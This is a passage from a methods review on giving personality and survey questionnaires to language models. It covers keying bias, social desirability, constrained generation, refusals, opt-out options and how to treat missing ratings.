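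Among these instruments, those with a larger share of reverse-keyed items tended to have a lower average correlation between items (r = −.95, 95% interval −.98 to −.90). The average correlation was .61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items and about zero on balanced instruments. On one behavioural task, alpha reached −.52. A researcher could therefore predict how reliable a test would look for these models almost entirely from its share of reverse-keyed items.

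For people, the same relationship was much weaker, at −.41 (95% interval −.68 to −.05). Their answers remained consistent on balanced instruments, as one would expect if they reflected a real trait. On all-forward instruments, people were less consistent than the models.

To test whether the correlations between F and R arise because models misunderstand negated items such as "I do not get angry easily", Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation. The correlations hardly changed. They also varied how they asked the questions by showing or hiding earlier items, limiting the output or reading the probabilities directly, and reversing the order of the answer options. The relationship with keying held in all ten conditions, with correlations between −.83 and −.95.

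Reversing the options for every item does not remove the bias because all the answers still lean the same way. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, so that a preference for high numbers would count as agreement in one half and disagreement in the other. This would take less work than writing new reverse-keyed items, but they did not test it.

### Agreement, rejection or social desirability

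A natural explanation for the bias is that models tend to agree. Psychologists call this tendency acquiescence in people, and training a model to be helpful might strengthen it. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found early evidence for it in three models that took a 50-item personality questionnaire. They defined "agree bias" as the average answer to forward-keyed items minus the average rescored answer to reverse-keyed items. In the notation above, this is (θ + b) − (θ − b) = 2b.

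All three models leaned towards agreement. The agree bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with an average near zero in a sample of more than a million people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were clearly outside the normal human range. GPT-4 was more biased than 89% of the people, which is high but not unusual enough to rule out chance. However, Sühr and colleagues pooled the items of all five traits, so real differences between the traits can also affect this measure if some traits have more forward-keyed items than others.

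Meyer and colleagues reject agreement as a general explanation because some of their 56 models gave answers that were too high and others gave answers that were too low. A general habit of agreeing would have pushed nearly all of them upwards. The bias was also fairly stable within each model, so it was not just noise.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found no general tendency to agree. Braun gave five models classification tasks with legal texts and worded each question in several ways. In the neutral version, the model chose between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". The other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. The table shows how often each model rejected the first label across 3,394 English questions:

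| Model | Neutral choice | "Is it...?" (no) | "Do you agree...?" (no) | "Do you disagree...?" (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% |

Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the counts do not support this for the last version. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of neutral answers that chose the second label, such as "Void". But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so the "no" answers should be compared with the neutral answers that chose the first label. All five models answered "no" less often than they chose the first label in their neutral answers.

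The models rejected the first label more often in every other version than in the neutral one. They may tend to reject statements, or they may have trouble with the word "disagree". Neither explanation fits well with a general habit of agreeing. But the German and Polish questions showed no consistent pattern, and classifying a contract clause is a different task from rating a statement about oneself.

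Another possible cause is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied the number of items per prompt. With one item per prompt, GPT-4's average scores on the five traits were between 2.87 and 3.64. With 20 items per prompt, scores on the four desirable traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points and the neuroticism score fell by 0.85. The average change was 0.82 points, or 1.20 times the standard deviation among people.

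Salecha and colleagues think that models give more desirable answers when they can tell they are taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised the questionnaire from five random items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five items at once. This supports their explanation, but seeing several items together could also change the answers for other reasons, such as by encouraging the model to be consistent.

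To test whether agreement could explain the effect, they rewrote the questionnaire in two versions, one with all items reverse-keyed and one with all items forward-keyed. If the models had agreed more as the prompt grew longer, scores on the all-reverse version should have moved in the opposite direction. The scores still moved in the desirable direction, but by only 0.37 points, compared with 0.76 points on the all-forward version.

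The smaller change on the all-reverse version may simply mean that GPT-4 responded less strongly to negated statements, since the rewritten items contained negations. If agreement explained part of the effect, the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should have fallen between the two versions, but its change of 0.82 points was larger than either.

Desirability and directional bias are separate problems. A model biased towards calm-sounding answers rates "I worry about things" low and "I keep my cool" high. This moves F and R in opposite directions, so the equations attribute the change to the trait, not to bias. Balanced keying protects a score from a tendency to agree with items, but not from desirability. If all the models in a panel describe themselves equally favourably, desirability does not affect the differences between them.

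The results of Salecha and colleagues are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues, because Meyer and colleagues mostly asked one item per chat, where the desirability effect should be weakest. When Salecha and colleagues asked GPT-4 one item per chat, its scores were close to the midpoint of 3, as were the trait estimates of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested.

Changing the response format can reduce socially desirable answering. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* gave nine models 50 invented personas and asked them to answer either honestly or in a way that would make a very good impression. On ordinary rating scales, asking for a good impression moved scores on all five traits in the desirable direction for every model. The researchers then put the same 60 statements into 30 pairs. The statements in each pair were about equally desirable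 but described different traits, and the model rated which was more accurate.

The pairs greatly reduced the effect for most models but did not always remove it. They also recovered the personas' intended traits somewhat less well, perhaps partly because 30 comparisons provide fewer answers than 60 ratings. The experiment measured how models answer when told to impress, so it does not show how strongly they distort their answers without that instruction.

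The cause of the directional bias is still unknown. Models may be biased toward a certain digit, a position in the list of options, or agreement or disagreement itself. Comparing each model's answers before and after reversing the scale would help separate these possibilities. If a model is biased toward the digit 4, it will keep answering 4 when the labels are reversed, so its answers will change from agreement to disagreement. If it is biased toward agreement, it will answer with a different digit.

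### Simulated respondents use less of the scale

Models answer differently when given personas because personas give them different traits to express. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a 68-item survey about work as if they were real Lithuanian employees. Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items were negatively related in all 31 of the models they checked for this, as they are in people.

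This is consistent with the findings of Meyer and colleagues, who compared different models. All the personas played by one model share its bias. A constant bias adds no variance, so F and R can correlate negatively even if every answer is a point too high. Researchers who simulate respondents therefore have to check the average bias as well as the correlation.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did check for bias towards agreement, and it was small for most models. It averaged +0.24 human standard deviations and ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite. They could measure it on only two of the four questionnaires because the other two had no reverse-keyed items.

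The bigger problem was that the simulated employees used too little of the scale. The standard deviation of a simulated employee's answers was 0.79 points on average, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. The models chose the ends of the scale less often than people did and the midpoint more often. These answers depend on the items, but they understate how strongly people agree and disagree.

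Cronbach's alpha was higher than in the human data for 79% of the combinations of model and subscale, typically by .05. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute this to the narrow spread, but a narrow spread alone cannot raise alpha. If every answer moved halfway towards its item's average, the correlations between items would stay the same, and so would alpha. The models' answers must also have been more strongly correlated across items than people's. The researchers suggest that a model may turn a persona into a single impression, such as "hardworking", and apply it to items that real employees distinguish.

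The way a researcher turns probabilities into answers can narrow the spread further. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 models that return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. By default, they averaged the scale points, weighted by probability, and rounded the result. If a model gives 2 and 4 a 50% chance each, this method records a 3, even though the model gave 3 a probability of zero. Averaged over respondents, the full probabilities were much closer to the distribution of human answers than the rounded answers were.

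### Scales read backwards

A model can also respond to the content of an item but put its answer at the wrong end of the scale. Respondents to the European Social Survey use a scale from 1 to 5, where low numbers mean agreement, to say whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Suppose the real averages are 1.5 in a very accepting country and 3.0 in a less accepting one. A model that correctly identifies the more accepting country but treats 5 as agreement might give averages of 4.5 and 3.0. All its answers are valid, but they rank the countries in the wrong order.

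Wang found many such reversals. On 11 of the 42 survey items, the averages Qwen 2.5-7B produced for the 30 countries correlated negatively with the real ones. Ten of these were among the 13 reverse-coded items, on which a higher number means less of what the question asks about. The correlation for the item about gay men and lesbians was −.82. The direction of the scale alone explained 66% of the variation in the model's accuracy across items.

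Adding the country's name to the persona improved the correlation for 27 of the 29 items that were not reverse-coded, but for only one of the 13 that were. This also suggests that the model had useful information about the countries but misread the scale, since without that information the name should have made little difference to either group.

Wang tested this explanation with an experiment on 22 of the items. The personas either included the country's name or left it out, and the prompt either gave the scale as bare numbers or named its two endpoints in words. Wang excluded two reverse-coded items because the model's answers to them hardly varied, so ten reverse-coded items remained in the analysis.

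When the scale had only numbers, including the country's name improved results on the forward-coded items and worsened them on the reverse-coded ones. When the endpoints were named, it improved results on every forward-coded item and on eight of the ten reverse-coded items. Wang measured these effects on the Fisher z scale, which makes differences between correlations comparable. With only numbers, the benefit was 0.39 larger for forward-coded than for reverse-coded items. With named endpoints, the difference was −0.03, too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

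The change between the two formats was therefore 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.79. The interval is wide because the experiment used few items, and the estimate depends partly on the choice of items. The strictest selection of eight reverse-coded items gave a change of only 0.16, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.27. Repeating the main analysis with Llama 3.1-8B gave 0.45, so the result does not depend on a single model.

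Naming the endpoints instead of using bare numbers raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages on the same 22 items from .32 to .65. It helped much less with simulating individuals. The median correlation between simulated and real answers within a country rose from .010 to .079, while a regression on five ordinary demographic variables reached .210.

Naming the scale's endpoints adds only a few words per item, and the checks for constant or one-sided answers cannot replace it. If a model reads a scale from 1 to 5 backwards throughout a personality questionnaire, each answer x becomes 6 − x. The difference between F and R keeps its size but changes sign. A trait score of 4 becomes 2, and a bias of zero stays at zero. The run still looks consistent because forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items agree after rescoring. Giving the model a persona with a known trait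 can reveal the mistake, since a model playing a very anxious person should agree with "I worry about things".

Researchers can make the same mistake when they score the answers. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė corrected the scoring of their earlier study, which had compared reversed human answers with unreversed model answers. The correction affected 13 of the 68 items. Their main conclusion held, but the ranking of the models changed.

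## Restricting the model to valid answers

Researchers can prevent many unusable answers by limiting what the model can write. The main methods, from least to most restrictive, are:

- **Instructions:** the prompt asks for a number and nothing else.
- **Answer prefix:** the software writes the start of the reply, such as "My answer is", and the model continues from there.
- **Token probabilities:** the software ignores the text and records the rating that the model considers most probable as its next token.
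- **Restricted generation:** the software blocks every token that would break a fixed format.

The alternative is to let the model write freely and classify the text in a second step.

### Instructions and answer prefixes

Instructions work well for some models and hardly at all for others. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no midpoint. When the prompt listed the options but did not insist on a choice, one version of Mistral 7B gave a valid answer to 75.8% of the statements, and two versions of GPT-4 gave no valid answers.

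The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The same Mistral model now gave only valid answers, while GPT-4 still gave few or none. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying once the prompt included threats.

Later models have mostly been more compliant. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) told nine models that they must pick an option and answer only with its label. About 96% of the 167,400 outputs contained a valid answer, though only 83.6% of those from Llama-3.2-3B did. Adding "You better do not refuse the answer" made two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B, refuse more often on most topics.

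Even a recent model can refuse almost every question in a set. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, a 2026 study of Swiss political questions, had to leave Gemini 3.1 Pro out of its referendum analysis because the model refused 98% of the referendum questions in the main condition.

An answer prefix such as "My answer is" prevents openings like "Sure, I can help with that", but a model can still continue the prefix with "that I have no personality". Ahnert and colleagues tested a prefix only together with a restricted vocabulary, so their results do not show how well a prefix works alone.

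### Reading the probabilities directly

To read a rating from token probabilities, the software looks at the first position of the reply and compares the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and so on. This avoids parsing text but requires a different first token for each option. On a scale from 0 to 10, some models split "10" into "1" and "0", so a high probability for "1" could mean a rating of 1 or 10. The probabilities may also be incomplete. OpenAI's interface, for example, returns only the 20 most probable tokens, which may not include every rating.

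The most probable rating at the first position can differ from the answer the model then writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for six models on 414 questions from US opinion surveys. They differed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and in 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. In many of these mismatches, the model refused to answer in its text, but the software still picked the most probable letter among the options.

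An example answer in the prompt can distort the result further. When the prompt ended its example with "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C for about 85% of the questions with the largest Llama 2 model. When the prompt had an instruction to start with a single letter but no example, the method picked C for about 32%. The answers in the model's text were more evenly spread. A questionnaire prompt with "Answer: 3" as its example could similarly skew the results toward 3.

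*Look at the Text*, a 2024 study of multiple-choice questions, also found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the prompt changed. The exception was a Mistral model whose first-token answers already matched its written ones. The models tested are old, and the mismatch between the two kinds of answer was smaller in larger models, so the size of the problem today is uncertain. Researchers can estimate it by comparing the two methods on a sample of their own items.

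### How restricted generation works

In restricted generation, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before it picks the next one. This is called masking. The software then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model is about to answer an item on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Possible next token | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
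|---|---|---|
| start of a refusal | 0.70 | 0 |
| "3" | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50 |
| "4" | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 |
| "2" | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.17 |

The model would most likely have refused without masking. Masking makes it always give a rating, which is always 3 at a temperature of zero. The recorded answer is based on only 30% of the model's original probability.

Another model might have started with probabilities of 0.495 for "3", 0.33 for "4" and 0.165 for "2", and so would have given a valid answer 99% of the time without masking. After masking, its probabilities would be the same as in the table, so the recorded data cannot be used to tell it from the model that usually refuses.

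A simple remedy is to report the probability on valid tokens before masking, which is 0.30 for the first model and 0.99 for the second. Values for individual items are more useful than an average over all items because refusals often cluster on particular topics. If a provider does not return probabilities, researchers can estimate a similar figure by generating unrestricted answers and calculating the share that are valid.

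The probability on valid tokens has to be measured at a temperature of 1, because lower temperatures favour the most probable token. In the example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this probability from 0.30 to about 0.07 with the same model.

A low value may indicate a refusal, but the model may also have been about to write "Sure, my answer is 3" or to spell out "three". Reading a few unrestricted outputs for the items with the lowest values will usually show which explanation is right. A high value does not guarantee a clear answer, since "3" can also be the start of "3 or 4".

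A fixed output format, or schema, applies masking at every position. One of the schemas used by Ahnert and colleagues allows only a short piece of JSON with the label "answer_option" followed by one of the permitted options. The label is already in place when the model reaches the rating, which makes a refusal a less natural continuation. The probability on valid tokens may therefore be high at that point even if the model would have refused in an ordinary chat, so this method also requires a small unrestricted sample.

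Answer options of several words create another problem, because the software checks one token at a time. Suppose the options are "Men are better", "Women are better" and "No difference". A model starts with "No" 60% of the time, "Men" 25% and "Women" 15%. After "No", it would write "comment" in 95% of cases and "difference" in 5%. The software blocks "comment", so the model answers "No difference" 60% of the time. Without the restriction, it would give that answer 3% of the time (0.60 × 0.05), which is 7% of its valid answers. Using single digits as the answer options avoids this problem.

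Restricted generation guarantees a valid format but not a meaningful answer. Meyer and colleagues used it and still collected five runs with the same answer to every item. A model that would otherwise refuse every item could produce such a run if "3" were always the most probable of the valid ratings. The probability the model assigns to valid tokens would reveal this, but not a model that confidently answers "3" to everything.

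### A comparison of eight methods

Ahnert and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these methods, generating 32 million answers with eight methods. Three read token probabilities, either at the first token, at the first token with a restricted vocabulary, or after an answer prefix. Another three use a JSON schema, in which the model gives one option, writes its reasoning before choosing an option, or states a probability for every option (a "verbalised distribution"). In the last two, the model writes freely and then either assigns its own text to one option or gives a probability for each.

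The researchers used ten open-weight model configurations from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two were Qwen models with reasoning switched on. Each model received descriptions of real survey respondents and had to predict their answers. Three of the four surveys asked about vote choice, one in the United States and two in Germany. The fourth had seven questions about social and cultural change, which 500 Americans had answered on a five-point scale.

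To measure accuracy for individuals, the researchers used the macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every answer option equal weight. Invalid answers counted as wrong. They also presented the options in four ways, as full text or with labels such as A, B and C, each in the original and the reversed order. Fleiss' kappa measures how well the answers agreed across these versions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The table shows each method's gain in F1 over the first-token method, and its kappa for the largest models:

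| Method | Gain on the three vote surveys | Gain on the rating-scale survey | Kappa, models with 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | baseline | baseline | .27 |
| First token, restricted vocabulary | .05 to .08 | −.032 | .53 |
| Answer prefix | .01 to .07 | −.021 | .32 |
| Restricted choice | .15 to .24 | .015 | .74 |
| Restricted choice after reasoning | .14 to .22 | .052 | .69 |
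| Verbalised distribution | .12 to .23 | .011 | .60 |
| Free text, then one option | .13 to .22 | .037 | .76 |
| Free text, then a distribution | .11 to .21 | .018 | .69 |

Token-probability methods did worst on the vote surveys, partly because they produced more invalid answers, especially with reasoning models. Restricted choice did best overall and used far less computing time than free text. Ahnert and colleagues therefore recommend trying restricted generation first and advise against using token probabilities.

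The evidence for rating scales is much weaker. On the only survey with such a scale, restricted choice improved the F1 score by .015, which was not statistically significant. Letting the model reason first improved it by .052. The researchers also compared the distribution of answers within groups, such as women or residents of a region. On the rating-scale survey, restricted choice matched these distributions slightly less closely than the first-token method, while the verbalised distribution matched them slightly more closely.

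The kappa values exclude results with more than 10% invalid answers, so the figures for the first-token method come only from settings in which it worked reasonably well. With restricted choice, kappa was .74 for the largest models but only .18 for those with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so small models gave valid answers that changed when the format changed.

Ahnert and colleagues measure success by whether the model's answers match human answers. This is the right test for a simulation, because a researcher can compare each forced answer with what the real person said. Matching human answers does not show that restricted generation is a good way to measure a model's own tendencies, a use they explicitly exclude from their study.

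### Does forcing change the answer?

Röttger and colleagues object that forcing a choice reveals little about a model that would not choose by default. They examined 100 invalid answers that models gave when they were not told they had to choose. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. It argued for both sides in 63 and refused outright in only six. Most of these answers cannot be expressed on a four-point scale without a midpoint.

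They also compared multiple-choice answers with longer texts, such as blog posts, in which GPT-3.5 or Mistral 7B had to take a position. For 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in the longer texts. Mistral did so for 23. No statement changed in the opposite direction. Random variation would have produced changes in both directions, so the format must have had a systematic effect.

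This experiment, though, compares two ways of forcing a choice rather than forced answers with free ones, because the prompts for the longer texts also demanded a clear position. Changing the prompt's wording also produced contradictory positions in the longer texts, on 13 statements for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral, compared with 23 and 14 in the multiple-choice format.

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) also found large effects of answer format in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters the same questions as multiple choice, as statements to rate, and as open questions. Mistral 7B showed the most gender bias of the three in the multiple-choice format and the least in open text. One reason was that the models more often declined to name a man or a woman when they could write freely.

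Their rating-scale results show how a forced rating can mislead. Some questions, such as who is bad at maths, could not be answered from the text. The rating-scale version had no "undetermined" option, so the researchers counted ratings near the midpoint as neutral. But the models often chose ratings towards the ends of the scale. Strong disagreement with "The boy is bad at math" may reflect a rejection of the stereotype, or only the lack of support for the statement in the text. The researchers acknowledge that their scores cannot separate these two cases.

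The format does not always matter this much. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, a 2026 study of simulated workers, had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios. The model either chose one of three ways to handle emotions or rated each from 1 to 5. The links between personality and strategy were largely the same in both formats. For example, more conscientious characters expressed their real feelings less often. Both formats required an answer, so the test does not show what the model would have done if it could decline.

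Researchers also disagree about which way forced choices shift a model's answers. *The Neutral Mask*, a 2026 paper on political bias, suggests that forced choices may create an apparent left-wing lean in models that would otherwise present several views. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which forced answers became nearly random after corrections for the order and labels of the options, another in which cultural patterns grew stronger without forced choices, and a third that found fairly consistent answers across formats. No standard correction converts forced answers into the ones a model would give freely.

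Free text is an imperfect standard for comparison, because reading it also introduces errors. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of assigning models' written answers to survey options. Simple text matching was right 55% of the time. A small language model was right 35% of the time without examples and 72% with four examples. Its accuracy rose to 96% after training on 80 annotated answers and 99% after training on 1,000, so reading free text accurately is possible but takes some annotation work.

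Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 as their classifier, and it made one error in 200 texts. Its task was unusually easy because the prompts had asked for a clear position, and only ten of the texts were neutral, mixed or refusals. Merzlyakova and colleagues used a classifier that put refusals, neutral answers and off-topic answers into one category. They warn that it may have put too many answers in it, which would make the open-text answers look less biased than they were.

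When researchers use a model to simulate human respondents, restricting it to valid answers is a sensible default, with a check against real answers. When they study the model itself, they should also collect unrestricted answers to at least some of the items and report how often these agree with the forced ratings.

### Adding a "cannot answer" option

A restricted format can include an option for declining, such as "X = cannot answer", so that the model can refuse without breaking the format. Rupprecht and colleagues note that this can also reveal which topics a model declines to answer about because of its training.

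The option has to appear in the prompt as well as in the list of permitted tokens. In the masking example, the model is unlikely to write "X" unless the prompt explains it. If "X" had a probability of 0.001 before masking, it would have about 0.003 afterwards, and nearly all the refusals would still become ratings.

Rupprecht and colleagues gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without a "Don't know" option, 25 times each. For Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the distribution of answers was identical in both conditions on about three quarters of the questions. For the two smallest Llama models, this was true of only 11%, although such models also vary a lot between identical prompts. Without the "Don't know" option, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tended weakly to move towards the middle of the scale, so a midpoint rating from such a model may be a hidden refusal.

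Models can use such an option too often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to true-or-false questions. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points because they declined many questions they had previously answered correctly. Replacing "Unknown" with a random unrelated word had a similar effect, so some of the choices must have come from the presence of an extra option rather than from uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference.

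Models can also use the option too rarely. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) offered "none of the above" in selection problems. No model chose it when a solution existed. When there was no solution, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose it only 3% of the time. These rates do not carry over to questionnaires because personality items, unlike these problems, have no correct answers. Together, the two studies show that a count of "cannot answer" choices does not directly measure how often a model has no answer.

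An opt-out can improve the remaining data if it removes mostly weak answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between two values at a time, such as privacy and truthfulness, and compared the resulting rankings with the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, they did so in 48% to 100% of cases. After the researchers excluded these answers, the rankings matched the choices in the dilemmas better. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about .2 to about .7.

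When Mahajan and colleagues allowed the same options in the dilemmas, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models. So many answers were neutral that too few choices remained for a stable ranking. An opt-out in a questionnaire could also leave too few ratings to calculate a trait score. The missing ratings would be a finding about the model, but a researcher who needs a score for every model has to plan for them.

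The wording of the option matters too. *Think Again!*, a 2025 study of models' opinions, instructs the model to select "the designated refusal option" if it refuses, but the example of that option is "No opinion". A model without an opinion and a model that refuses to share one would therefore give the same answer. On a personality questionnaire, "does not apply to me" and "I decline to answer" should be separate options, and neither should also serve as the midpoint of the scale.

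The code for the option should be a letter, because a number can end up in the score. Rupprecht and colleagues used −1 for "Don't know" and 1 for answers such as "Very important". An extraction rule that drops the minus sign would score "Don't know" as the strongest endorsement. The position of the option should also vary between runs, because all nine models they tested favoured the last answer.

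Researchers can test an opt-out such as "cannot answer" before using it by adding some items that do not apply to a language model, such as one about knee pain, and some that any model should be able to rate, such as "I answer questions in writing". A model that declines both kinds is overusing the option, and one that rates the item about knee pain is underusing it. Replacing "cannot answer" with an unrelated word on some items would show how often models choose the extra option regardless of its meaning.

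## Dropping, repeating or replacing unusable answers

Even with a good format, some ratings will be missing. An opt-out makes refusals easier to count, but it doesn't supply the missing ratings. The researcher can drop the unusable answers, ask again or fill in a number, and the right choice depends on why the rating is missing.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Ratings are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to anything in the study. For example, a server fault might cause one request in fifty to fail, regardless of the model or item. The remaining ratings are then a fair sample, and leaving out the missing ones only makes estimates somewhat less precise.

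Ratings are, confusingly, called "missing at random" if the chance that a rating is missing depends on something the researcher has recorded, but not otherwise on the rating itself. Suppose a researcher asks a model the same item 20 times with each of two prompts. The ratings average 4 with prompt A and 2 with prompt B, but half the outputs from prompt A are broken, regardless of the rating they would have contained. The 30 remaining ratings average 2.67. Averaging the ratings for each prompt separately, and then averaging the two results, gives 3.0, as the complete data would have.

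Ratings are missing not at random if whether a rating is missing depends on its value, even after accounting for all the recorded data. For example, a model might rate a politician's honesty when its rating would be favourable and decline when it would be unfavourable. The remaining ratings are then too high on average, and the researcher can't correct this using the recorded data alone.

Refusals usually belong in this last category. Models tend to refuse items on particular topics, and even for a single item, an output's opening words can affect both whether it includes a rating and how high that rating is. For example, an output that begins "As an AI, I don't go to parties" is more likely than others to end without a rating, and any rating it does contain will probably be low. The outputs with ratings are therefore not a random sample of all outputs.

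There is good evidence that missing answers depend on the questionnaire. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, 31 of 50 models gave a usable answer to all 100 items of a general personality inventory, but only nine did so on an anxiety inventory of about 40 items. If answers had been missing completely at random, more models would have given usable answers to every item on the shorter questionnaire.

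Showing that the missing ratings would have differed from the others is much harder, since nobody has seen them. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* describes its missing answers as not missing at random because they were concentrated in three of the eight models. This concentration rules out answers missing completely at random. But the researcher knows which model produced each output, so the answers could still be missing at random. Treating refusals as not missing at random is a cautious assumption that the data alone can't prove.

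When a model simulates real respondents, the researcher can make a partial check by comparing the human answers where the model refused with the human answers where it gave a rating. When the model itself is the subject, there may be no hidden rating to recover.

### One item asked 20 times

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same item 20 times on a scale from 1 to 5. The model refuses 12 times and gives eight ratings: two 3s, four 4s and two 5s. The eight ratings average 4.0. The table shows what different treatments make of the 12 refusals:

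| Treatment | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the refusals | 32 / 8 | 4.0 |
| Ask again until there are 20 ratings | average of the 20 ratings | about 4.0 |
| Replace each refusal with the midpoint, 3 | (32 + 36) / 20 | 3.4 |
| Replace each refusal with the lowest rating, 1 | (32 + 12) / 20 | 2.2 |
| Replace each refusal with the highest rating, 5 | (32 + 60) / 20 | 4.6 |

**Dropping the refusals** shows how the model rates when it gives a rating. This is useful for predicting the output of a program that discards refusals. It gives a good estimate of the model's overall attitude only if the refusals are unrelated to the ratings. Six of the eight ratings are a 4 or a 5, so the model agreed in 75% of its ratings but in only 30% of its 20 outputs.

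Repeating a question until the model gives a rating estimates the same average as dropping the refusals, but more precisely because it produces more ratings. If each attempt has a 40% chance of producing a rating, collecting 20 ratings takes 50 requests on average, 30 of which end in a refusal. A researcher who saves only the ratings will report 100% coverage for a model that usually refuses. Saving every attempt, including the refusals, avoids this error.

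These figures assume that every attempt uses the same prompt in a fresh chat. If the researcher adds "You must choose a number" after a refusal, the new rating is a response to a different prompt and should be reported separately. Repeating the prompt rarely helps at a temperature of zero, because the model will usually refuse again. Repeating works best for failed requests, because they produce no answer to select for or against.

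**Filling in the midpoint** treats a refusal as a neutral opinion. The resulting 3.4 looks the same as the score of a model that answered all 20 times and leaned slightly towards agreement. A model that refuses every item would score at the midpoint on every trait. The score is useful for checking how much the refusals affect a result, but not as the main result.

Replacing each unusable answer with the average of the other ratings keeps the score at 4.0 but makes it look more precise than it is. The standard error, which measures how much an average would vary between repeated samples, is 0.27 for the eight real ratings. Adding 12 artificial 4s reduces it to 0.10, although they contain no new information.

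**The lowest and highest possible averages**, 2.2 and 4.6, assume only that each missing rating would have been on the scale. Researchers can use them to test a conclusion. For example, the data do not establish that the model leans towards agreement, because 2.2 is below the midpoint of 3. A researcher who wants to claim that the model agrees must argue that the 12 missing ratings would have averaged more than 2.33, which is the value that would make the overall average exactly 3.

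These bounds are easy to calculate for any item. If a share q of the ratings is missing and the others average m, then

lowest average = (1 − q)m + q × lowest rating

highest average = (1 − q)m + q × highest rating

The distance between the two bounds is q times the range of the scale, so here it is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points. The bounds account only for the missing ratings, not for random variation between repeated samples, so small samples need a wider margin.

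### Averaging the valid answers

Many studies average the valid answers and say little about the rest. Ai and colleagues did this with up to 50 runs per model. They used five prompts so that no single prompt would determine the result, but dropping invalid runs can leave a model with runs mostly from one prompt, and the average then mainly reflects that prompt. They do not report how many runs went into each average.

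The study kept five of its original twelve models, partly because their answers were about as consistent as people's. This selection probably favoured the models in the main comparison, which correlated questionnaire answers with choices in described situations. The average rank correlation was only .22 for the models, compared with .78 for people, so dropping the less consistent models is unlikely to have created this gap.

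Liu and colleagues asked each survey question with eight different prompts. They coded refusals and null values as −2 and averaged the ratings from the remaining prompts. Leaving out prompts can change the average, because answers varied across prompts for 56.3% of the questions. Two models with the same opinions could get different averages because they refused different prompts.

When a model chose more options than the question allowed, they also tried removing the request for JSON, asking again in ordinary language and reading the reply themselves. An answer recovered this way is a response to a different prompt from the original.

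Coding a refusal as a number such as −2 carries the same risk as the −1 that Rupprecht and colleagues used for "Don't know", because a program may average it with the ratings. Six ratings of 4 and two refusals would then give 2.5 instead of 4.0. It is safer to leave the cell empty and record the reason in a separate column. A related error affected the human data in an early version of Wang's study, which used the wrong missing-data codes for the shorter scales. Correcting it raised the median correlation from .418 to .431 and reduced the number of items with a negative correlation from 12 to 11.

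### Dropping questions

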